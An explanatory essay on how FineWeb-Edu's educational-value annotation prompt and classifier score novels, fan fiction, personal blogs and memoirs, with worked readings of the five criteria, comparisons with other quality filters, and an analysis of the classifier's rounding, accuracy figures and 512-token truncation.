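# Fiction and First-Person Narrative under Educational-Value Scoring of Web Text

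## How web text is scored for educational value

Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages for training language models, in 2024. It holds about 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face researchers used a small machine-learning model to score every page in a much larger collection, FineWeb, from 0 to 5 for educational value. They discarded pages that scored below 3, which removed more than nine tenths of the text. Novels, fan fiction, personal blogs and memoirs went through the same scoring as informational pages.

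Stories show people wanting things, making choices, and answering for what they did more plainly than other text does. A novel can show why someone decides to betray another person and what follows, which an encyclopedia's definition of betrayal does not. A filter that removes stories leaves a model fewer such examples to learn from. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, point out that almost nobody has studied how much narrative pretraining corpora contain. They suggest that the choice of training text may be part of why language models write weak stories, but they did not test this.

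### Pretraining and the raw web

Developers train a language model in stages, and the first, pretraining, is by far the largest. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and in this stage the model acquired the structure of language and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Later stages teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

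Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been saving copies of public web pages since 2007. Its April 2024 snapshot alone covers 2.7 billion pages. A lot of this text is poor material, such as menus, cookie notices, lists of keywords and duplicate pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that training on this material makes models worse, but heavy filtering can leave too little text, since developers usually train on the data only once or a few times.

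FineWeb's first filtering rules blocked adult sites by address, kept pages that a language detector classified as English, and removed repetitive pages, which left 36 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Deleting near-copies within each snapshot reduced that to 20 trillion, and a final set of rules reduced it to 15 trillion. These final rules check only surface features, and one drops any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. A novel chapter in ordinary paragraphs should pass, but a page of short-lined verse would probably fail, so some creative writing was likely gone before anyone scored a page for educational value.

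A model-based quality filter tries to distinguish clear explanations from muddled ones, which can't be done by counting line lengths. Someone decides what good text looks like, and a model learns to score pages accordingly. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, cites earlier arguments against such filters and relies on rules instead.

*FineWeb*, Hugging Face's long online account of the project, concedes that "high quality" is "not a very well defined term" and that people can't always recognise it by looking at a document. The team therefore trained small models on different versions of the data and compared their benchmark scores. This is a sensible engineering test, but it makes quality depend on the benchmarks. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found that two popular benchmarks favour very different mixtures of web text: MMLU, which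 tests academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense.

### From 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 pages at random from one FineWeb snapshot and prompted Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, to score each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Running a model that large over all of FineWeb would have been too expensive, so they trained a much smaller one, the educational classifier, to reproduce its scores. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens still took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. They then kept only the pages that scored at or above a set threshold.

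| Corpus | Lowest score kept | Tokens | Part of FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | none | 15 trillion | 100% |
| Larger educational version | 2 | 5.4 trillion | 36% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3 | 1.3 trillion | under 9% |

The gap between the last two rows consists of pages that scored exactly 2. These come to about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly three times as much text as everything that scored 3 or higher. For a genre whose pages tend to score 2, the choice between a threshold of 2 and a threshold of 3 determines whether most of its pages are kept.

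Hugging Face chose a threshold of 3 after comparing small models trained on text filtered at several thresholds. Stricter thresholds raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The team thought the dataset made with the looser threshold was also good enough to publish.

Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) argue in *GneissWeb* that filters that remove around 90% of the data leave too little for the first, broad stage of pretraining. They built a 10-trillion-token alternative from FineWeb by combining milder filters. Their objection is to the amount of text removed, and it would apply even if the filters removed every genre in equal proportion.

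### Where the idea came from

The practice of using a large model to judge educational value started with computer code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described training a small programming model called phi-1. They thought most public code was poor training material because it was full of boilerplate, fragments that depend on other files, and logic buried in undocumented functions. They conjectured that a model would learn better from text with the qualities of a good textbook. So they had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts", and trained a simple classifier on the ratings to sort the rest. A small model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, whereas one trained on the filtered code reached almost 18% in well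 under half as many training steps.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that Microsoft's team applied the same technique it had used on code to general web text and kept 88 billion tokens. Most people could say what makes code instructive for a beginner, but it is much less obvious what would make a short story deserve the same rating.

By 2024, companies were using the method to train widely used models. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes web data "heavily filtered" by "educational level". The team filtered the data this way because it preferred to reserve a small model's limited capacity for reasoning, although the result of a Premier League match on a given day, for example, might be good training data for a frontier model. Meta's version centred on the team's own quality requirements rather than on education. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the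 team prompted the older Llama 2 with these requirements, used it to judge whether web documents met them, and trained a faster classifier on the judgements. Separately, the team cut back on kinds of content it considered over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment.

Neither company released its filter or the filtered text. Hugging Face credits both and presents FineWeb-Edu as an attempt to do the same thing openly. That openness is largely why researchers can study the effects of this kind of filtering.

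*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent use of the method, in training Upstage's Korean and English model with 102 billion parameters. Like FineWeb-Edu, Upstage scored documents from 0 to 5 for their suitability for primary and grade school, but it trained its scorer on material that people had labelled. The first phase of training had only a basic check for noisy text, so the model trained on a broad sample of the web before the filter was tightened. A later phase kept roughly the top 50% of content by educational score, and the next kept the top 35%. That last cut is about as strict as FineWeb's threshold of 2 and much less strict than a threshold of 3, although the underlying text differs too much for a close comparison. Phi-3's argument about scarce capacity concerned models small enough for a phone, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model of this size.

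Other teams use Hugging Face's classifier directly or copy the procedure behind it. *IMU-1* (2026) applies the classifier to a different web corpus to train a small model, raising the cutoff from 2.75 to 3.2 between training stages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) copies the procedure for Arabic, using Qwen2.5-72B to score 100,000 pages. *Edu-QuRating* (September 2026) reports better average benchmark results than FineWeb-Edu in single training runs, but it also filters for educational value. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (October 2026) includes the FineWeb-Edu classifier among the data selection methods it compares.

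Developers can have a model score web text for something other than educational value. For example, the general-purpose prompt in *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes the scoring model's task as building a library for a new mind, which needs "everything from children's stories to technical manuals".

### What counts as a story

Narrative here means text that tells a sequence of events that happen to someone in a setting, whether the events are invented or true. Johnson and colleagues use a similar definition and add a narrator. They also treat narrative as a matter of degree, called narrativity. This suits the web, where a recipe that opens with a grandmother's kitchen has some narrative and a short story has much more.

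Fiction is narrative with invented events. Fan fiction is fiction that fans write about characters or worlds from someone else's work, usually to post free online. A memoir is an author's true account of part of their own life. A personal blog is one person's running record of experiences and opinions, and it can mix narrative, such as a post about a week in hospital, with other writing, such as a ranking of headphones.

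Researchers who measure what a filter does to these genres need labels that a machine can apply to billions of pages. The most useful come from Wettig and colleagues, whose WebOrganizer classifiers give each page one of 24 topics (what it is about) and one of 24 formats (what kind of text it is). The formats fit the genres loosely:

- A novel chapter falls under Creative Writing, together with short stories, poems and song lyrics. Fan fiction has no label of its own and presumably lands here as well.
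- A blog post falls under Personal Blog, whether it tells a story or airs an opinion.
- A memoir by a professional writer falls under Nonfiction Writing, alongside editorials, essays, profiles and obituaries. An amateur's memoir may well end up in Personal Blog.

WebOrganizer's topic labels can mislead anyone interested in fiction. It classifies stories by their subject, and its Literature topic covers literary criticism, linguistics, philosophy and related subjects. Wettig and colleagues give the example of a book excerpt about a first date, which belongs to Social Life. A study guide to *Jane Eyre* is therefore Literature, but a chapter of the novel may well not be. Writing about fiction explains things, as a textbook does, so an educational filter could keep a great deal of it while discarding the novels themselves.

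### Share, amplification and survival

A filter's effect on one genre can sound mild or drastic depending on which number is reported. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 billion tokens has 40 billion tokens of sea stories and 30 billion of recipes, and a filter keeps 100 billion tokens in total.

| | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share before | Share after | Amplification factor | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
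| Sea stories | 40 billion | 2 billion | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Recipes | 30 billion | 6 billion | 3% | 6% | 2 | 20% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The share is the percentage of a corpus that one kind of text makes up. The amplification factor is the share after filtering divided by the share before, so anything under 1 means that the filter treated the genre worse than average. The survival rate is the fraction of the genre's own tokens that remain, and it follows from the other figures:

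survival rate = fraction of the whole corpus kept × amplification factor

For the sea stories, survival is 10% × 0.5, or 5%. Their share halved, but 95% of their text is gone. The recipes' share doubled, but they still lost 80% of their tokens. Share matters for the mixture a model is trained on if its developer uses a fixed number of tokens, and survival matters for how much distinct material is left.

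At FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3, a genre filtered at the average rate would lose about 91% of its text, and a genre would need an amplification factor of about 11.5 to lose none. At a threshold of 2, the average loss is 64%. A factor measured at one threshold may not hold at another, because a genre whose pages mostly score 2 may keep most of its text at a threshold of 2 and lose nearly all of it at 3.

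## What the annotation prompt rewards and how stories fare under it

Whether a story scores 2 or 3 depends first on the annotation prompt, the instructions Llama-3-70B-Instruct followed when it labelled the sample pages. Penedo and colleagues print it in full. It opens with a general question about whether the extract has high educational value and could be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". It then lists five criteria, each worth one point. Llama had to justify its total in up to 100 words and then state the score.

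Stories lose points because the prompt's criteria describe a different kind of page. The words "story", "fiction" and "narrative" do not appear in the prompt, so Llama had no instruction to mark stories down.

### The five points

A page earns the first point if it has "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even with advertisements around it. Most true stories can qualify, such as a memoir that mentions a war or a blog post about a hospital stay that names a disease. A novel can also qualify if it conveys something about a period, a place or a trade. A chapter about two people arguing in a kitchen may contain no such information. It would then score 0 unless Llama classifies human feeling as an educational topic, a term the prompt doesn't define.

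The second point is for a page that deals with "certain elements pertinent to education" without matching educational standards closely. The page might mix educational and other material, skim its subject, or present it in a disorganised way. A story with facts scattered through the plot is such a mixture, so it should reach 2 fairly easily. This criterion is odd, though, because it describes faults. An excellent textbook chapter is neither superficial nor disorganised, so on a literal reading it would miss the second point while earning the other four. The list works only if Llama treats it as a scale on which each level describes a better page than the one below.

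The third point decides whether a page gets into FineWeb-Edu. To earn it, the page must be "appropriate for educational use" and introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula". It may resemble the opening of a textbook or a basic tutorial, and gaps or some extraneous material are acceptable. Stories usually miss this point because they leave readers to work out the concepts for themselves. A novelist might show a man reading his wife's letters and growing colder towards her for weeks without ever mentioning jealousy, whereas a psychology lesson would name jealousy, define it and give an example. A chapter in which a ship's boy learns to find his latitude from the noon sun would have a better chance.

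For the fourth point, a page should be like "a chapter from a textbook or a tutorial", with little irrelevant material and nothing too advanced for grade school. It is unclear whether the page must also include the "exercises and solutions" listed in the criterion. Stories almost never do, unless a teacher has added comprehension questions. This is also the first criterion to include clear and consistent writing, which it combines with similarity to a textbook. The prompt gives no separate point for good prose, so a beautifully written chapter that introduces no curriculum concept gets nothing for its style.

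The fifth point requires a page "perfectly suited" to teaching at primary or grade school. It should follow detailed reasoning, offer "profound and thorough insights into the subject matter", and be free of "any non-educational or complex content". Many novels offer profound insights into people, but plot, dialogue and description would presumably count as non-educational, and characters who are hard to judge are complex, so a novel would have to become an essay to meet the last requirement.

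### Why the points add up, and why they stop at grade school

Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that an additive scale, borrowed from earlier work on models that grade their own answers, worked best. Llama could check one criterion at a time and build up the score in steps, whereas a single rating would have required it to choose one of several predefined categories at once. The reasoning is sensible, but the additive form makes the points seem more independent than they are, because meeting the later criteria can't make up for a missing curriculum concept.

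The team aimed the prompt at younger pupils to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts. The paper also mentions middle school, but the prompt mentions only primary school and grade school, which mean the same thing in American usage.

The prompt's wording doesn't support the idea that this rule keeps adult fiction out because it is too difficult. The limit on difficulty applies at the fourth and fifth points, while the third explicitly allows concepts that are "too complex for grade school students". According to the dataset's public page, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, a threshold of 3 let the team keep some high-level educational pages as well. The sample rows on that page include an astronomy conference abstract about gamma-ray bursts blowing holes in the gas of spiral galaxies. The abstract is too advanced for most ten-year-olds, but its score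 of 2.77 rounds to 3.

Adult fiction can't benefit from the same allowance, because a subject such as an affair isn't a school topic at any level. It may also fail the requirement to be "appropriate for educational use", because the general question at the top of the prompt frames the whole judgement around a classroom of children, where sex, violence and swearing would count against a page. So the rule that the team added to hold back technical papers may well do more harm to adult novels than to the papers themselves.

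### Six pages read against the criteria

The scores in this table are readings of the prompt's wording, and Llama's actual labels could differ.

| Page | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable with a moral | yes | yes | perhaps | only with added questions | no | 2 or 3 |
| Literary novel chapter | perhaps | unlikely | no | no | no | 0 or 1 |
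| Fan fiction chapter | unlikely | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Blog post on caring for a sick parent | yes | perhaps | unlikely | no | no | 1 or 2 |
| Memoir of a historical event | yes | yes | perhaps | no | no | 2 or 3 |
| Study guide to a novel | yes | yes | yes | perhaps | no | 3 or 4 |

The fable *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* is about honesty, which primary schools teach, so it should get the first two points. The third depends on whether Llama classifies "nobody believes a liar, even when he tells the truth" as a key concept. Fables have an advantage over other fiction here because the moral is written out at the end. On its own, the story is too short for the fourth point and has no exercises, but a teacher's version with questions and answers might get it. The story can't get the fifth point because half a page is too short for a profound and thorough treatment of a subject.

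**The literary novel.** F. Scott Fitzgerald's *This Side of Paradise* opens with the parents of its hero, Amory Blaine. His father is an ineffectual man who grew rich when two elder brothers died. A reader learns something about wealthy Americans of the period, which could earn the first point. The second is harder to earn because the chapter doesn't treat the period as a subject. It introduces no curriculum concept, so it can't earn the third point, and it has none of the textbook features required for the fourth. Fitzgerald conveys his views on money and vanity through irony, which would count as complex under the fifth. Llama might score the page higher if it took into account how an English teacher could use it, but the criteria mostly describe what is on a page and hardly cover its use in teaching.

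In a hypothetical piece of fan fiction, two characters from a television series spend a chapter deciding whether to report a friend to the police. One thinks of the victim, the other of what they owe the friend, and they part on bad terms. The chapter is a full example of moral choice, but it would probably score 0. Even the first point is doubtful, because facts about an invented world aren't basic information on an educational topic. An author's note asking for comments would count as further non-educational material. The chapter covers no school subject, so it gives no basis for awarding the second or third point, let alone the fourth or fifth.

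A woman writes a blog post about her father's dementia, describing the tablets he forgets, the night he went missing, and a quarrel with her brother over a care home. The symptoms are basic health information and earn the first point. The mix of symptoms and family life fits the second criterion quite well, provided Llama rates the post as having enough about the illness. To earn the third point, she would have to explain what dementia is and how it progresses. The quarrel shows the most about how people behave under strain, but it counts as extraneous on this scale. Nothing in the post resembles a textbook chapter or a lesson for children, so it scores 2 at most.

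In a memoir, an elderly man remembers leaving London as an evacuee in 1940. The text seems likely to earn the first two points because schools teach the Second World War. It could earn the third if Llama reads an extract explaining why the government moved children out of cities, but could miss it if the extract comes from the same chapter and describes homesickness and a strange bed. The fourth point is unlikely without exercises or a wider account of the war, and one boy's memories are too personal for the fifth.

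A study guide to *Animal Farm* has chapter summaries, a list of themes and a quiz with answers. It states its concepts outright and follows a school syllabus, so it should easily get three points. The quiz helps it earn the fourth point, but pupils usually read the novel after grade school, which makes that point less likely. Political allegory is also too complex for the fifth. The guide still scores higher than every story in the table, and it is the only one of the six texts that looks safe from removal at FineWeb-Edu's threshold.

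### What the public labels and sample pages add

Hugging Face published Llama's labels as a dataset called fineweb-edu-llama3-annotations. The six readings are based only on the prompt's wording, not on the labels, and anyone can test them by looking up the stories in the dataset.

In *Do you have samples with scores in 0-1.5 range?*, a thread on the dataset's discussion page, RASMUS asked for low-scoring examples to help train a Finnish classifier. A member of the dataset's team replied that 70% of the labelled pages score below 2. A story that scores 2 therefore scores higher than most labelled pages but still falls one point short of the threshold for FineWeb-Edu. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) could find only 11 pages labelled 5 in a file of about 450,000, so the top score is rare for any kind of text.

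Ali and colleagues also had people apply the same prompt. They took 100 pages at each of Llama's scores from 0 to 4, plus the 11 pages it scored 5, and had three people score each page. If at least two people gave the same score, they used that score. Otherwise they used an average.

| Score | Pages with this label from Llama | Pages with this score from people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 186 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
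| 2 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 100 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 |

Human readers were much stricter than Llama, giving 3 or more to 119 pages against Llama's 211. The sample had equal numbers of pages at most scores by design, so these counts don't represent the web as a whole, and the paper doesn't break them down by genre. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about attributing low scores on stories to Llama, since human readers with the same instructions might be harsher. The readers were colleagues of the researchers, nearly all from computer science and related fields, and only one of the fifteen had a degree in English studies. A panel of primary school teachers might have read the criteria differently.

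The scores also depend on which model does the labelling. Hugging Face tried two Mixtral models alongside Llama 3. The larger gave scores similar to Llama 3's, but the smaller gave higher scores and didn't fully keep to the scale. When the team averaged all three models, scores rose, and a model trained on data filtered that way did worse. The team suspected that averaging let in more low-quality pages. Some borderline stories may have come in with them, but nobody reports having checked.

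The sample rows on the dataset's page give some idea of which narrative pages are kept. One is an account of a balloon flight in 1783, written in the present tense like the start of a novel: "The place, Lyons, France. Preparations are being made for a journey." It scores 3.47, above the threshold. A blog essay arguing that Jane Austen's novels are really about independence scores 2.75, which rounds up to 3. Both fit the readings above, because the first tells a story about a school subject and the second explains novels. Another sample, a fact sheet for parents on when to seek help for a child with emotional problems, scores 3.38, even with its acknowledgment that the decision "can be difficult and painful". The blogger with the sick father writes about a similar kind of decision, but she describes one family instead of giving general advice.

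One row that begins with a list of blog categories, such as "Creative teaching and learning (28 posts)", scores 2.64, which is harder to defend. Apparently a page can score well by being about education without teaching anything. If so, a story set in a school might score slightly higher than it deserves.

These rows are weak evidence because they show only pages that passed, and their scores come from the educational classifier, which adds its own errors when it copies Llama's labels. In a broader comparison, Penedo and colleagues sorted 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu into topic clusters and compared the sizes. History, culture and politics made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while entertainment, film and theatre made up a smaller share. This is consistent with the war memoir being more likely to pass than the fan fiction, but the clusters group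 pages by subject and don't separate stories from other writing.

### But stories do teach

People learn from stories what it is like to be someone else and what tends to happen when someone lies. Teachers rely on this. Primary classes read stories often, and much of English teaching is about novels, plays and poems. On this view, a score of 0 for a chapter about loyalty and guilt is a mistake.

A defender of the prompt can answer that Hugging Face asked Llama only how useful a text would be in lessons for young children, so a low score does not mean that a book lacks worth. A brilliant legal judgment would also score badly.

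The answer is fair, but it doesn't fully justify the criteria. If the standard is use in lessons, many stories should score well, since a six-year-old learning to read needs stories more than textbook chapters. The general question at the top of the prompt allows for that, but the criteria mostly don't, because they treat a useful page as one that looks like a textbook. The pilot run by Ali and colleagues suggests that people ordinarily mean something slightly different by educational value, since some annotators partly misunderstood the task even with the written prompt, and the researchers had to hold a training session. The paper doesn't specify what the annotators misunderstood, so it may have had nothing to do with stories.

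Developers use FineWeb-Edu to train general-purpose models, not to plan lessons. The prompt's narrow question about educational value makes a low score for a novel chapter defensible, but it doesn't justify deleting the chapter from a general corpus. Penedo and colleagues relied on benchmark scores to justify that step.

### Other definitions of educational value

If stories score poorly because the prompt's wording centres on school, a looser definition of educational value should raise their scores. At least two such definitions exist, and the evidence from them is mixed.

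Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, left out any mention of schools, ages or curricula. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo two extracts at a time and had it choose the one with more educational value, for example because it includes "clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers". After 250,000 such comparisons they trained a model to turn the choices into ratings, using a standard formula:

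probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating of B − rating of A))

Suppose an explanation of photosynthesis is rated 2 points above a short story, and the story 2 points above a spam email. The formula then predicts that GPT-3.5-turbo would prefer the explanation to the story about 88% of the time, and the story to the spam just as often. These ratings separate the story from the spam, whereas on FineWeb-Edu's scale both could score 0.

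The team preferred comparisons because models seemed better at them. In a small test, the team ranked ten documents by writing style and measured how well GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced that order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The model reached 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it rated each document from 1 to 10. This is a reason to be wary of reading much into the difference between a 2 and a 3 in Llama's scores, but the test concerned style and an older model, so it doesn't show that those scores are unreliable.

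For stories, though, the looser wording seems to have helped little. To check each criterion, Wettig and colleagues picked 40 documents they considered clearly strong and 40 they considered clearly weak. For educational value, the strong examples were mainly textbooks and Khan Academy lessons, while the weak ones included ten fantasy and science fiction books, as well as reality television transcripts and gossip posts. So the people who wrote this criterion shared the low view of genre fiction, at least as teaching material, and GPT-3.5-turbo's judgments matched theirs in 98.2% of comparisons.

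The researchers also had a separate criterion for polished and beautiful writing, and fiction did very well on it. The strong examples included ten fiction books and two Shakespeare texts. In the ten-document test, they ranked the opening of *This Side of Paradise* first, ahead of a scientific abstract on gene editing and a featured Wikipedia article, though the same opening probably earns 0 or 1 under Hugging Face's prompt. In the paper's impact statement, they warn that their ratings "do not measure the social or literary value of a text", a warning missing from Hugging Face's prompt.

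Book ratings were also quite spread out. Every source, including books, had some extracts in the top 5% of the corpus for educational value, but the paper's book category isn't limited to fiction. Wettig and colleagues also noticed that some highly rated documents were about schools or universities without being educational, much like the list of blog categories in FineWeb-Edu.

The loosest definition comes from Tsui and Nguyen, in *Low Latency CPU Based Educational Value Classifier With Generic Educational Value*, who released a small, fast classifier in May 2024. They had Microsoft's Phi-3-mini decide whether a text has high or low educational value "for a student", and left it at that. They avoided a fuller definition because they thought the matter subjective and weren't sure how much instruction a small model could handle. Their classifier learned from a million of these judgements and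 gives any text a score between 0 and 2. They ran it on the first 100,000 documents of many datasets, including Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks, articles and stories:

| Dataset | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Machine-written textbooks (the highest scorer) | 1.85 |
| Cosmopedia, Khan Academy subset | 1.42 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.37 |
| Cosmopedia, stories | 1.15 |
| FineWeb | 1.06 |
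| Wikipedia | 0.98 |

The stories score lowest among Cosmopedia's subsets but higher than the average FineWeb page, and even higher than Wikipedia. This is less encouraging for fiction in general because the stories are synthetic, and Tsui and Nguyen attribute the high scores of synthetic data to its having been generated for educational value. Machine-written stories of that kind are closer to fables than to Fitzgerald's fiction.

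Their individual examples suggest the opposite. They scored three passages about Arsenal, the football club. A general description of the club got 1.10, a summary of one season got 1.01, and an account of a single match, with shots, saves and a free kick, got 0.79. The subject is roughly constant, and the most narrative passage scored lowest. These are only three passages, and a match report is hardly literature, but general description still seems to score higher than an account of events, even under a definition that doesn't mention schools.

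Tsui and Nguyen then looked at why their classifier and Hugging Face's disagree. On one test set, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.41, where 1 would mean the same order. They examined 1,778 documents that their classifier scored at 1 or more and Hugging Face's scored at 0 or 1. They attributed most of the disagreement to differences in how educational value was defined. Hugging Face's scores were lower because the material was too complex for primary or grade school, or because it didn't align closely with educational standards. Neither reason is specific to stories, but both apply to the novel chapter, and the second applies to nearly all fiction.

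Ali and colleagues' system, JQL, uses Hugging Face's English prompt word for word to judge pages in 35 European languages, so the prompt presumably affects stories in Irish and Armenian as it does stories in English. They did change the cutoff for keeping pages. Three newer models labelled the pages, with Gemma giving the highest scores on average, followed by Mistral and then Llama. The small classifiers trained on those labels still ranked pages in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.87. A memoir could therefore score 3 with one labelling model and 2 with another but hold the same place in the ranking.

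For this reason, Ali and colleagues argue that a fixed cutoff such as 3 has no general validity without extensive testing. They instead kept pages that all three classifiers ranked in the top 40%, or the top 30% in a stricter version. In the English labels, 70% of pages score below 2, so the top 30% would include pages that score 2. The comparison is rough because their pages come from other languages and had less filtering beforehand. But it suggests that the war memoir, and perhaps the post about the sick father, could pass a JQL filter and fail FineWeb-Edu's, even with the same prompt.

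## How the classifier turns a page into a score

The educational classifier scored all of FineWeb without the prompt. It was trained on the text of the 460,000 labelled pages and the score Llama gave each one, so the five criteria shaped it only through those scores. When Llama would give a memoir 3 points, the classifier's score is quite often not close to 3.

### From page to vector to number

The classifier has two parts. One is an encoder, a model that converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector or an embedding. Hugging Face used Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which has 110 million parameters and produces vectors of 768 numbers. The company Snowflake (2024) built it for search and trained it on about 400 million pairs of a query and a document, then on about a million harder examples that also included a document that didn't fit the query. A query's vector should therefore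 be close to the vectors of texts that answer it. In Snowflake's demonstration, the query "Where can I get the best tacos?" has a similarity of 0.30 to "Mexico City of Course!" and 0.23 to "The Data Cloud!"

A vector used for search mostly has to record what a text is about. It matters much less often whether the vector records that the text is a story or an explanation, because few people search by that distinction.

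The other part is a linear regressor, which converts the vector into a score:

s = w · e(x) + b

Here x is the page, e(x) is its vector, w is a list of 768 weights, b is a constant and s is the raw score. The dot stands for multiplying each number in the vector by its weight and adding the results. For example, if the vector had only three numbers, (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), with weights of (4, −2, 3) and a constant of 1, the score would be 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 1 = 3.1.

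Penedo and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, so training adjusted only the regressor and left the vectors as Snowflake's search training had made them. By their description, that means fitting 769 numbers, which takes little compute and makes memorising individual pages difficult. But two pages with nearly the same vector must get nearly the same score, however different they seem to a reader. The regressor also computes a weighted sum, so if dialogue generally lowers the score, it does so by the same amount in a gossip column and in a lesson written as a conversation, unless the encoder already distinguishes the two.

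The labelled pages came from a snapshot taken in the tenth week of 2024. The team trained on 410,000 of them and held back 50,000 for validation. Training ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and the team kept the version that did best on the validation pages. Hugging Face gives slightly different figures in its online account, 450,000 and 45,000. It may matter slightly that the team applied a classifier trained on 2024 pages to snapshots going back to 2013, when personal blogs were more common and perhaps looked different.

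### Does a raw score of 2.5 pass?

Llama gave whole-number scores, but the regressor outputs fractions, so the score needs rounding before anyone applies a threshold. The code in Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the model's public description, limits the raw score to the range from 0 to 5 and then rounds it with Python's standard function. That function rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so both 1.5 and 2.5 become 2.

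| Raw score | Rounded score | Passes threshold 2 | Passes threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 1 | no | no |
| 1.50 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2.49 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2.50 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2.52 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 3.47 | 3 | yes | yes |

A page therefore passes if its raw score is above 2.5 and fails if it is exactly 2.5. The published data are consistent with the code, since the lowest raw score in Hugging Face's dataset preview is 2.52. The scores in the sample rows are all multiples of 1/64, and the next multiple above 2.5 is 2.52 when rounded. Some pages must have scored exactly 2.5, and Hugging Face appears to have dropped them.

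Few stories will depend on that tie. The half point below 3 matters much more, because a "threshold of 3" is in practice a threshold of just over 2.5. A story can pass with a raw score of 2.6, which Llama could not give.

### What an F1 of 82% measures

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% at a threshold of 3. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the fraction of the pages kept that belong there, and recall is the fraction of the pages that belong there that the classifier keeps:

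F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter that keeps one excellent page and discards a thousand others like it has perfect precision but very low recall, so its F1 is close to zero.

"Belong there" means that Llama gave the page at least 3. The team treated Llama's labels as the truth, so if Llama and the classifier both gave a fine short story 0, the test counted that as a success. No person judged a story during training or testing. An F1 of 82% measures how well a small model copies a large one, and it would be just as high if the large one were wrong about fiction.

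The headline figure also overstates the classifier's performance. Hugging Face published a full table comparing the classifier's scores with Llama's on 46,867 pages held out of training. Llama gave 4,339 of these pages a score of 3 or more. The classifier gave 3,513 pages such a score, and 2,679 pages were in both groups. The classifier's precision is therefore 76%, its recall 62% and its F1 68%.

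The reported F1 of 82% is probably an average across the two groups of pages. F1 works out at 97% for pages to be discarded, which are more than nine tenths of the total, and 68% for pages to be kept. The mean of the two is just under 83%, close to the reported figure. Correctly discarding most of the web is the easier task, and the 68% is more relevant to which stories get through.

The same table gives the odds for a page at each of Llama's scores:

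| Llama's score | Held-out pages | Kept at threshold 3 | Kept at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 7% | 69% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 55% | 98% |
| 4 | 807 | 87% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 125 | 86% | 100% |

A page that Llama scored 3 had only a slightly better than even chance of getting into FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face attributes the errors mostly to noise in Llama's labels. Noise is surely part of it, since a page that got 3 on one run might get 2 on another. But the classifier's scores also tend to be too low. It kept 19% fewer pages than Llama would have, and it gave a 5 to only three pages, against Llama's 125. Regression tends to do this because, when the vector leaves the score uncertain, the safest guess is closer to the average. Llama's average score on these pages was about 1.3, so a page that deserves a 3 gets pulled down below the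 threshold.

### The first 512 tokens

The encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 words of ordinary prose. When a user, divonysus, asked in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier* what happens to longer pages, the Hugging Face team answered that the classifier truncates them to the model's context length. The score therefore depends only on the opening of a long page, but if the opening passes, the whole page goes into the dataset.

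Pages often exceed the classifier's 512-token limit. Of the 40 sample rows in the Hugging Face preview, 21 are longer than that by the dataset's own count, which divides words slightly differently from the classifier's. The account of the 1783 balloon flight has 1,401 tokens, so its score of 3.47 is based on a little over a third of the text. The longest page in the preview has about 159,000 tokens, as many as a long novel, and its score is based on about 0.3% of them.

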